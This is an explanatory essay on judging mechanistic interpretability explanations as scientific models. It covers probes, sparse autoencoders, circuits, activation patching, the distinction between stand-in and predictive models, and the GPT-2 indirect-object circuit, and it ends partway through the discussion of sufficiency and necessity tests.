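# How to evaluate mechanistic interpretability explanations as scientific models

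## What interpretability explanations and scientific models are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by describing what happens inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as uncovering the mechanisms that make the network work. The results are diagrams, labels and step-by-step procedures, all far simpler than the network they describe. That makes them scientific models, in the same sense as a physicist's model of the solar system or an engineer's model of a harbour. The field has no settled way to tell a good model from a bad one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement of results than on compact mathematical laws.

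### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or numbers that encode a text, passes them through a series of stages called layers, and outputs an answer, such as a probability for every possible next word. Within a layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With this function, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0.

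These intermediate values are the network's activations. The weights stay the same once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. The network's layers then update these lists, partly through attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's. In a sentence about Marie Curie, a head might copy information from "Marie" to a later "she".

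Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and compute its exact response to any sentence. But the weights are a list of more than a hundred million numbers, which doesn't show which part of the network does what, or what the network will do with a kind of sentence that nobody has tried. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) traces this difficulty to how networks are made. Programmers choose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the learning procedure. An automated process then adjusts the weights until the answers are good, and this determines which units do which job. Interpretability researchers try to explain the resulting organization, and often compare themselves to an engineer who has a program's machine code and wants the readable source.

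Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A method that highlights the influential part of the image would correctly point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why a written word outweighs a visible apple. Researchers who examined the inside of CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written text. This finding helps explain the mistake and makes it possible to predict others like it.

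### What researchers extract from a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, for example, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the network, records the activations *h* for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. They find the same gap between encoding and use in human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many regions of the visual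 system, but activity in only some of them predicts how the person will categorize it.

Probes start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to look for properties without naming them in advance. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would serve as the units of explanation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, provided that only a few of the concepts are active at a time. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull them apart again. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a small two-layer network. In a common form, the first layer turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, and the second rebuilds an approximation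 *h′* from that list:

*z* = max(0, *Ah* + *b*)

*h′* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *A* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *h′* while penalizing active entries of *z*, so that only a handful of the many thousands of entries account for each activation. The entries are called features, though some researchers prefer "latents" because "feature" already has several other meanings.

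Features come without names, so a researcher usually names one by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. ESM-2 is a network trained on protein sequences. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders recovered features from it that match binding sites, the places on a protein where other molecules attach. The label "binding site" is a hypothesis about the feature, and Sharkey and colleagues treat all such labels as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

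A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that is supposed to produce a particular behavior. For example, a language model given the text "ABABA" tends to predict "B". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) presents the standard explanation. A head in an early layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list. At the final "A", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, picks out the earlier positions with the record "preceded by A". Those positions hold "B", and the head copies "B" towards the output. Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than one based on a probe, because it specifies parts and what passes between them. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the network's own computation, which researchers measure in several ways.

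The last product is a proposed *algorithm*: a procedure that the network is supposed to carry out, whichever components do the work. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The researchers who took the network apart proposed something stranger, a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. In outline, on a clock with *n* hours, the network represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*n*, for a few whole numbers *k*. It does the same for *b*. School trigonometry gives the cosine of a sum of two angles:

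cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

With this and the matching rule for sines, products of the stored values give the angle for *a* + *b* without adding *a* and *b* directly. Each candidate answer *c* then gets a score, which is the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*) over the chosen values of *k*. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

Not everyone would call all four of these products mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical and two cultural uses of the word. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes inside the network, while the broad one covers any study of a network's internals. One cultural use refers to the work of a particular research community, and the other to interpretability research as a whole. A probe without a causal experiment is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Some researchers favour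 a still stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output, and even the induction-head explanation does not meet it.

### Ablation and patching

Testing claims about causes requires experiments, and neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can stop the calculation at any point, overwrite a value, and let the calculation continue.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, so the resulting damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output, or its output on another input from the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the latter resampling ablation and notes a drawback: the researcher has to supply paired inputs.

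Activation patching also moves values between inputs, and it takes three runs. Say the first input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on the first input and stores its activations, then runs it on the second and notes the answer, "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum sentence again but replaces one activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that affects the answer. A refinement called path patching does this for a single route between components. By switching off heads or connections this way, researchers can search for a small set that accounts for most of the model's behaviour. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measures a circuit's size by the number of components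 needed to account for 90% of the model's prediction.

Both techniques establish that a component matters under the conditions of the experiment, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with zebra finches, whose singing broke down at once when experimenters suddenly silenced one brain region but recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect overstated the region's own part in singing. In neural networks, ablation can also understate a component's role. Later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so a head that normally contributes a lot may look dispensable. Patching results can also change with the choice of the second input and the quantity measured.

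### What a scientific model is

A scientific model represents a selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target, and scientists use the model to reason about that target. Machine-learning researchers also call the trained network a "model", but in interpretability the network is the target and the explanation is the scientific model.

The San Francisco Bay Model is a good example of a scientific model. It is a concrete replica of the bay, about an acre and a half in size, which the US Army Corps of Engineers finished in 1957. The Corps wanted to test proposals such as the Reber Plan, which would have dammed the bay in two places to create freshwater lakes. The replica is a thousand times smaller than the bay horizontally but only a hundred times smaller vertically. This distortion is deliberate, because at a uniform scale of 1:1,000 a metre of water over a mudflat would become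 a film one millimetre deep, too thin to flow like a tide. The exaggerated depth also changes the friction on the moving water, so adjustable copper strips set into the concrete slow the flow until it matches recorded tides (Day, 2003, *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*). According to John Elrick's 2016 article for the American Association of Geographers, the engineers had to check the replica against measurements from the real bay before they could forecast anything. They then tested the dams. According to Day, the tests showed that the plan would not save the 2.4 million acre-feet of fresh water its promoter claimed, and that it would have produced fifteen-foot tides in a bay where about four feet is normal.

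Philosophers call such departures from the truth idealizations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* divides them into two kinds. Aristotelian idealization leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to the question. The Bay Model has no wind, which is harmless in a study of dams but a defect in a study of drifting oil. Galilean idealization deliberately introduces something false, such as the Bay Model's tenfold exaggeration of depth. Many models contain both kinds. The textbook model of the planets, for example, omits all but a few properties that bear on motion and treats the planets as perfect spheres. The entry also notes that no scale model is faithful in every respect, so anyone who calls a model faithful has to say in which respects.

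The induction-head explanation also contains both omissions and distortions. It omits nearly all of the network, and it treats each head as having one job, although Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads, like neurons, often have several. Neither fact refutes it. It should be judged by whether its omissions and distortions matter for the question someone wants to answer with it. That depends partly on the explanation's purpose, since some explanations are meant to match the network's internal parts and others only to predict its behavior.

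Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* distinguishes three things that people conflate in conversation: a mechanism in the world, a representation of that mechanism, and an explanation, which answers a why-question by referring to the mechanism. For induction heads, the mechanism is a set of operations that occur when GPT-2 or a similar network runs. The representation is the diagram in the paper. The explanation is the answer to why the network predicted "B". An accurate diagram can still fail to answer the question at hand. For instance, a diagram that covers only the cases the network gets right may not show why it got a particular sentence wrong.

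### The network and the world it learned from

An interpretability explanation is about a network, which has usually learned from data about something else, such as proteins or planets. Posner and colleagues warn against treating an explanation of the network as an explanation of what the data describe. They write that interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*" (by "model" they mean the network).

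In their starkest case, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the paths of planets. The networks learned to predict those paths accurately, but probing them revealed no sign that they had learned Newtonian mechanics. Newton's law of gravitation is an excellent model of how the planets move, but it would be a wrong explanation of how these networks reach their predictions.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating an explanation of a network as an explanation of the system its data describe. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A study of their attention patterns found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes regulate which. That may be a good explanation of the two networks, but it would mislead a biologist who read it as a map of gene regulation.

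Posner and colleagues count this as a limitation because they want AI systems that make scientific discoveries. It isn't a limitation for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular network, because an explanation should reveal that network's errors and shortcuts. Hu and colleagues propose also using interpretability to study the outside world, by treating a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses about the domain. Those hypotheses then need support from new data or experiments that don't depend on the network. The protein feature from ESM-2 shows why questions about the domain and questions about the network need different tests. A laboratory can check whether other molecules attach at the sites where the feature is active. A positive result would tell biologists something about proteins, but finding out whether ESM-2 uses the feature to make its predictions would still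 require intervening on the network.

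## Models that stand in for a mechanism and models that predict

An explanation of a network can describe its mechanism, as in the claim that ESM-2 uses a certain feature to locate binding sites. It can also predict the network's behavior, as in the claim that ESM-2 will do badly on a certain family of proteins. Such a prediction can come true whatever happens inside the network.

A *stand-in model* is an explanation whose parts and organization are meant to correspond to parts and causal relations inside the target network, the trained network being explained. A *predictive model* is meant only to forecast what the target network will do within a stated range of conditions. These terms are not standard. The closest established ones are "mechanistic" and "phenomenal" models, from a philosophical debate about how to explain brains.

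### The mapping requirement

In 2011 the philosophers Kaplan and Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement to distinguish models that explain how a brain does something from models that only describe what it does. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote its two clauses. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organizational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. The dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

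The definition of a stand-in model applies this requirement to a neural network instead of the brain. For the induction-head explanation, the first clause requires that some identifiable part of the network adds a record of the preceding token. The second clause requires that erasing this record changes which position the later head copies from.

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) argue that a model meets the requirement by revealing something about the underlying mechanism. It need not reveal everything, and more detail does not automatically make it a better explanation. Craver is one of the two philosophers who proposed the requirement. A correct diagram of two attention heads can therefore be a stand-in model of a network with hundreds of them.

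Cao and Yamins ask whether deep neural networks can explain how primates see. Their network is the model and the brain is the target, whereas in interpretability the network is the target. They keep Kaplan and Craver's requirement but add two conditions, because the original leaves it unclear how abstract a model may be.

The first condition is that the model must run on new inputs of the kind the real system receives and produce the behavior in question. A diagram with one box per brain area fails because it can't take in a photograph and output the name of an object. The inputs must be new because a model could otherwise pass by reproducing data the researchers had already collected.

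The second condition governs what counts as correspondence. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, so neuroscientists who compare the same visual area in two animals usually try to reproduce each neuron *t* of one animal as a weighted sum of the other animal's neurons:

*t*(*x*) = *a*₁*s*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*s*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₘ*s*ₘ(*x*)

Here *x* is the image that both animals see, and the weights stay the same for every image. Cao and Yamins argue that the kind of translation that works between two animals is also the right kind between a model and an animal. A model then needs to match a monkey only as well as another monkey does.

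An interpretability researcher usually studies one network and can read every value in it, so there is often no population to compare. A part named in an explanation may correspond to a weighted combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. But the researcher still has to say beforehand which combinations are allowed, because a sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any two systems look alike.

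### Describing behavior without the mechanism

The definition of a predictive model starts from the phenomenal model, which Kaplan and Craver's requirement excludes. Siegel and Craver quote a later definition by Kaplan and Craver, in which a phenomenal model describes a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulating factors "without describing its relevant internal causal structure". A predictive model does the same, but it must also forecast new cases and come with a statement of where its forecasts hold.

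Such models do not explain how a behavior is produced. In an old joke, a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is only another name for the power to make people sleep. Saying that a network translates French because it has a "French-translation ability" has the same problem.

Yet a model of this kind can explain some things. Siegel and Craver's example is the ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The law helps explain the pop, because it relates the heating to the expansion and gives the volume the balloon would have had at another temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the question in symbols, and the answer has to come from the behavior of the molecules.

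Siegel and Craver call the first kind of explanation etiological, because it cites earlier causes, and the second constitutive, because it cites the parts of the mechanism and their organization. Both kinds apply to neural networks. For example, we can explain one of CLIP's mistakes etiologically by saying that it misclassified an apple because someone had stuck a written label on it, and we can give this explanation without knowing anything about CLIP's neurons. To explain why CLIP gives written words so much weight, we would have to describe its mechanism or its training.

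### One network, two rules

A very small network shows the difference precisely. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit *h*1 adds *a* and *b* and has threshold 1, so it computes "*a* or *b*". The hidden unit *h*2 adds the same inputs but has threshold 2, so it computes "*a* and *b*". The output unit subtracts *h*2 from *h*1 and has threshold 1, so it computes "*h*1 and not *h*2".

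| *a* | *b* | *h*1 | *h*2 | Output | *a* and not *b* | *b* and not *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A truth table with only the inputs and the output predicts this network perfectly. So do the rule "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)", which follows the wiring, and a rival rule, "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)", whose two halves give the values in the last two columns. There are only four possible inputs, so testing more inputs could not distinguish the three.

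An interchange intervention, which is activation patching used to test what an internal value encodes, can distinguish the two rules. We run the network on (1,1) and store *h*2, which is 1. We then run it on (1,0), where *h*2 would normally be 0, and overwrite *h*2 with the stored 1. The unit *h*1 is still 1, so the output unit receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs 0. The wiring rule has a part for *h*2, and with that part set to 1 it also gives 0. The rival rule has no such part, and since *a* and *b* have not changed, it still gives 1.

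The hidden units take the same values on (0,1) as on (1,0), but the rival rule's "*a* and not *b*" is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so the hidden layer cannot encode it, even in a disguised form. Reading the activations is therefore enough to reject the rival rule here. The swap also shows that the network uses *h*2, which readings alone do not establish. This is only one swap, though, and a thorough test would run them all.

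The rival rule still perfectly predicts what the network does with its four inputs, and is wrong only as a description of the network's parts.

The distinction between stand-in and predictive models differs from the one philosophers draw between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does. The rival rule is a good how-possibly explanation, because an engineer could build a network with one hidden unit for "*a* and not *b*" and another for "*b* and not *a*". It is false as a how-actually explanation of the network above. The truth table is neither kind of explanation, because it describes no mechanism. Most stand-in models begin as how-possibly explanations, and researchers experiment on the network's internals to test whether they are also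 how-actually explanations. More correct forecasts don't turn a predictive model into a how-actually explanation, because it doesn't describe a mechanism.

### Queries and risk

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show responses to photographs of people, offers a way to write all this down. It treats every explanation as a simplified substitute that answers questions about the network. To set an interpretability task, a researcher makes three choices:

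- a distribution of queries, *μ*, which lists the questions and how much each one counts;
- a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits, linear probes or logical rules;
- an error measure, *d*, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

A query may concern ordinary running ("what is the output on this input?") or an intervention ("what would the output be if this activation were 1?"). The risk of an explanation *e* is its expected error over the queries. For a finite list of queries that is

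*L*(*e*) = Σ *μ*(*q*) · *d*(*q*(*N*), *e*(*q*))

where *q*(*N*) is the network's true answer to query *q*, and *e*(*q*) is the explanation's answer. The best explanation for the task is the admissible one with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the researcher has picked the wrong class of explanations.

If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and the queries are the small network's four inputs, equally weighted, then the truth table, the rival rule and the wiring rule all have risk 0. Adding the swap as a fifth query, with all five weighted equally, leaves the wiring rule's risk at 0 but raises the rival rule's to 1/5. The truth table's risk also rises to 1/5, under the convention that forcing a part the explanation doesn't mention has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the same convention for circuits in an even smaller network, and proves that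 adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations with zero risk.

The rival rule's risk of 1/5 depends on how the queries are weighted. If the swap gets one hundredth of the total weight, the risk falls to 0.01, which looks excellent even though the rule has the wrong parts. A low average risk is therefore weak evidence for a stand-in model unless the interventions where rival mechanisms would differ get substantial weight.

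Familiar measures are special cases of this approach, so researchers who use them have already chosen a task, even if they haven't written it down. For a probe's accuracy, the queries are about the model running normally, and the admissible explanations are linear classifiers. The proportion of swaps an explanation predicts correctly is one minus its risk when the queries are swaps that all count equally.

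Someone who offers a predictive model can choose which questions it covers, as long as they state the range. The range may be film reviews in English, or it may include an intervention, as when an engineer wants to know only whether adding a certain vector to the activations will make a chatbot more polite. Someone who offers a stand-in model has less freedom, because the model has to cover what happens when any of its parts is changed and what passes along each of its connections. They can limit the inputs to which the explanation applies, but they can't exclude questions about *h*2 while still claiming that *h*2 computes "*a* and *b*".

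### A table of every intervention

If a stand-in model differs from a predictive model only in answering more queries, then a predictive model could become a stand-in by answering enough of them. A lookup table that listed the result of every possible intervention on a network would then count as a stand-in, even though it would contain only rows of results, with no rule or diagram.

For the small network, this table is short enough to write out. A researcher can leave each of the two hidden units alone, force it to 0 or force it to 1, which makes nine combinations for each of the four inputs, or 36 rows. One row is the swap, with input (1,0), *h*1 left alone, *h*2 forced to 1, and output 0. A network with 100 such units would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rows for every input, too many to write out, and the activations of a real language model can take far more than two values.

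If the rows record only the output, all 36 are the same for the original network and for an altered one in which *h*1 also feeds into *h*2, so that *h*2 comes on only when *a*, *b* and *h*1 are all 1. Normally the added connection makes no difference, because *h*1 is always on when *a* and *b* are both 1. Forcing *h*1 to 1 makes no difference either. Forcing *h*1 to 0 may change *h*2, but the output is then 0 whatever *h*2 does. This table is a very large predictive model, but even though it records the output under every intervention, it doesn't show whether one hidden unit acts on the other, which is the sort of causal relation the mapping requirement is about.

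If the rows also record *h*1 and *h*2, they show that on input (1,1) with *h*1 forced to 0, *h*2 is 1 in the original network and 0 in the altered one. A reader could reconstruct the entire wiring by comparing rows. The table's columns correspond to identifiable parts of the network, and the relations among the columns match the causal relations among those parts. The table meets both of Kaplan and Craver's clauses, so it is a stand-in model.

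Many people will resist this conclusion, partly because a machine that answered questions by looking them up in the table would work nothing like the network. No part of it would do what *h*2 does. A similar case comes from a theorem in neural-network theory, which says, roughly, that a network with one enormous hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network computes. Cao and Yamins reject such a network as a model of the visual system even if it runs perfectly, because translating its units into a monkey's neurons would take a very different kind of mapping from the one that works between two monkeys. A lookup machine should be rejected as a model of the network too. But the table can also be read as a list of facts about *h*1 and *h*2, and that list is correct.

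The table is also useless to a human reader once the network is larger than a toy example. Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to be intelligible, meaning that people can work with it in their heads, and nobody can do that with a table of 10⁴⁷ rows. The table is therefore a very poor explanation, but an unreadable explanation can still be about the mechanism.

### Kinds, degrees or uses

The lookup table gives some reason to doubt that stand-in and predictive models are two separate kinds. The argument that they are separate is as follows.

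1. To explain how a network produces a behavior, a model has to contain some information about the network's parts and how they work together.
2. A purely predictive model contains none.
3. Correct forecasts, however many, do not supply it.
4. Therefore the two differ in kind, and no improvement in accuracy turns one into the other.

The first premise follows Siegel and Craver's account of constitutive explanation, and the second is true by definition. The third holds for forecasts about ordinary inputs, since even the complete truth table of the small network doesn't determine its wiring. It also holds for forecasts of outputs under intervention, as the altered network shows. But it fails when the forecasts also cover internal values, because a full set of those forecasts determines the wiring. Forecasting is then no longer distinct from describing the mechanism.

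Someone who prefers a scale of degrees can argue from the same table.

1. An explanation is a better stand-in the more internal interventions it gets right.
2. One can add these interventions one at a time.
3. Therefore a continuous series of models leads from the truth table to the full lookup table, and any line across it is arbitrary.

Some models fall between predicting a mechanism's output and standing in for the mechanism. For example, "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, except that forcing *h*2 to 1 makes it 0" is correct about one hidden unit but leaves out the other. Siegel and Craver also allow for such cases. They count a network model of how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue as a genuine though incomplete explanation if it captures only how the brain's mechanism is organized, without identifying which neurons are involved.

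A single scale is a problem because it mixes accuracy about outputs with accuracy about connections. The table of outputs gets every output right but leaves a connection undecided, while a rough sketch ("both hidden units receive both inputs, and *h*2 suppresses the output") gets the connections right but predicts hardly any output exactly. Neither is simply further along the scale than the other. The series also has a definite beginning, because the truth table mentions no internal parts, and an author who first mentions one is making a new kind of claim.

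On a third view, "stand-in" and "predictive" describe how people use an explanation, because its success depends on the question and on the correspondence someone claims. A formula like "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" by itself implies nothing about hidden units. One person can use it to fill in the output column, and another to claim that the network has a part for each bracket. An explanation can succeed in one use and fail in the other, as the rival rule does. The gas law likewise explains Anna's balloon without explaining why gases expand.

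Intending a model to stand in for a mechanism isn't always enough. The truth table can't stand in for the hidden layer because it has no parts to map. Authors also have to specify how a model will be used before they test it. Otherwise, a careless author could publish a circuit as the network's mechanism and, when an experiment goes badly, reply that it was only ever meant to predict.

With that proviso, treating the distinction as one between uses of a model fits these examples best. It explains how the rival rule can be perfect as a predictive model and wrong as a stand-in, and why the lookup table seems to become a different kind of model when someone imagines it as a machine. The two claims still commit an author to clearly different things, though a stand-in claim can cover more or less of a network. A model can also have both uses. The wiring rule passes as both, and a stand-in model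 that can be run, as Cao and Yamins require, will always predict something too.

In practice, researchers need both kinds of model. Williams and colleagues argue that the contrast between "behavioral" and "mechanistic" study is misleading, because researchers can use careful observation of behavior to identify what needs explaining and narrow down the candidate mechanisms. Unexpected behavior in edge cases and characteristic patterns of failure can be evidence for one algorithm over another. A good predictive model is often the best available description of what a stand-in model must explain.

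### Realism, pragmatism and pluralism

Someone who makes a stand-in claim assumes that the network contains something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a strong form of this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network that has learned to handle new cases already contains an explanation of its own behavior, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call this explanation the "ur-explanation", meaning the ideal account of the network's behavior in terms of its learned internal structure.

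This lets them separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations. The rival rule is behaviorally but not explanatorily faithful. But matching activations doesn't guarantee matching wiring. The altered network has the same activations as the original on all four inputs, although its wiring differs. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation to match the network's causal structure at every stage, which is closer to the mapping requirement.

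They also propose a definition of the field. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is

- *model-level*: about the neural network itself, not the larger product around it, with its search tools and prompting tricks;
- *ontic*: about things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions;
- *causal-mechanistic*: a step-by-step account from cause to effect, without gaps;
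- *falsifiable*: open to refutation by evidence.

An explanation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps, while "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives steps but relies on the aether, which doesn't exist. Predictive models fall outside the definition, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that they don't use "mechanistic" as praise.

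Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument for realism adapts a well-known one from the philosophy of science. If our best scientific theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new observations would be a miracle, so the theories are probably approximately true. They apply this reasoning to both networks and explanations of them. Networks succeed on new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. Likewise, a researcher's explanation that correctly predicts the activations at each layer probably corresponds to the network's ur-explanation.

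The second step also requires that the activations represent something. The three criteria for this come from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The unit *h*2 meets all three. It carries the information that both inputs are 1, the output depends on it, and the swap made the network treat (1,0) as if it were (1,1).

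Both steps are open to doubt. The networks that predicted planetary paths did so without any sign of Newtonian mechanics, the structure a physicist would have expected, so they are a counterexample to a simple version of the first step. The second step holds only if wrong explanations rarely succeed as well as right ones. This is plainly false for predictions about outputs, and researchers have to test it network by network for predictions about internal values. The argument is a reason to look for a mechanism, but it isn't proof that researchers have found it.

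*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist view that explanations are useful summaries for prediction, manipulation and control, and that no explanation of a network is correct independently of a purpose. But once a researcher has fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure, there is a fact about which explanation does best. Realists can keep their view, but they are expected to provide evidence that singles out one explanation, which they need anyway. The framework's weakness is that it doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing queries on which a favorite explanation wins. The remedy is to disclose the choice so that readers can object to it.

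Ayonrinde and Jaburi narrow the gap between the two camps further by accepting that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behavior. They also point out that every method relies on some theory. Training a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and that the network represents them linearly. The camps still disagree about whether one task has a special status. For a realist, the goal is to describe the network's own steps correctly, and other uses follow from that. A pragmatist sees this as one task among many, worth the effort when someone needs to know what will happen after an intervention.

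Williams and colleagues object to a different part of the realist picture, the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. When researchers train sparse autoencoders of different sizes, a single feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This "feature splitting" looks like a failure if only one set of features can be right. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where a neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism, and that step has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more real than the other. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different decompositions.

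The small network illustrates this pluralism. One can describe its hidden layer as two units, or as a single part that counts how many inputs are 1. In the second description, the values (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of *h*1 and *h*2 stand for counts of zero, one and two, and the output is 1 when the count is one. This coarser model also predicts the swap correctly, because setting *h*2 to 1 on input (1,0) raises the count to two and the output becomes 0. It does not cover the state in which *h*1 is 0 and *h*2 is 1, which never arises in normal use. A researcher who wants to know what the network does with its inputs may prefer the count, but one who plans to set individual units needs the two-unit model. Both are correct stand-in models at their own level of detail. The rival rule does not qualify as a correct stand-in model, because no grouping of the hidden units produces its parts.

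## Testing whether a circuit produces the behavior

The network with two hidden units was so small that a single swap was enough to show that an explanation was wrong. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 144 attention heads, and researchers usually begin with the more modest claim that a particular set of heads produces a behavior, without saying what each head computes. To test this claim, they remove the circuit, then remove everything except the circuit, and then check whether the circuit is missing anything the network uses or includes parts it doesn't need.

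### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

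The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the network gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

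A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries it out. They worked backwards, using path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that feed those, and so on. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

- *Previous-token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
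- *Duplicate-token heads* and *induction heads* act at the second "John". They signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group away from "John".
- *Name-mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- *Negative name-mover heads* do the opposite and lower the score of the name they pick out. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the network from being overconfident.
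- *Backup name-mover heads* mostly become important when someone ablates the regular name movers.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Let *F*(*X*) be the average logit difference when the components in *X* run normally and the researcher ablates all the others. *M* is the whole network, *C* is the circuit, and *M*∖*C* is the network without the circuit. Two of the tests are then simple fractions:

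sufficiency = *F*(*C*) / *F*(*M*)

necessity = (*F*(*M*) − *F*(*M*∖*C*)) / *F*(*M*)

A sufficiency of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole network, and a necessity of 1 means that removing the circuit eliminates all performance. Researchers who report a circuit's "faithfulness" usually mean some version of sufficiency.

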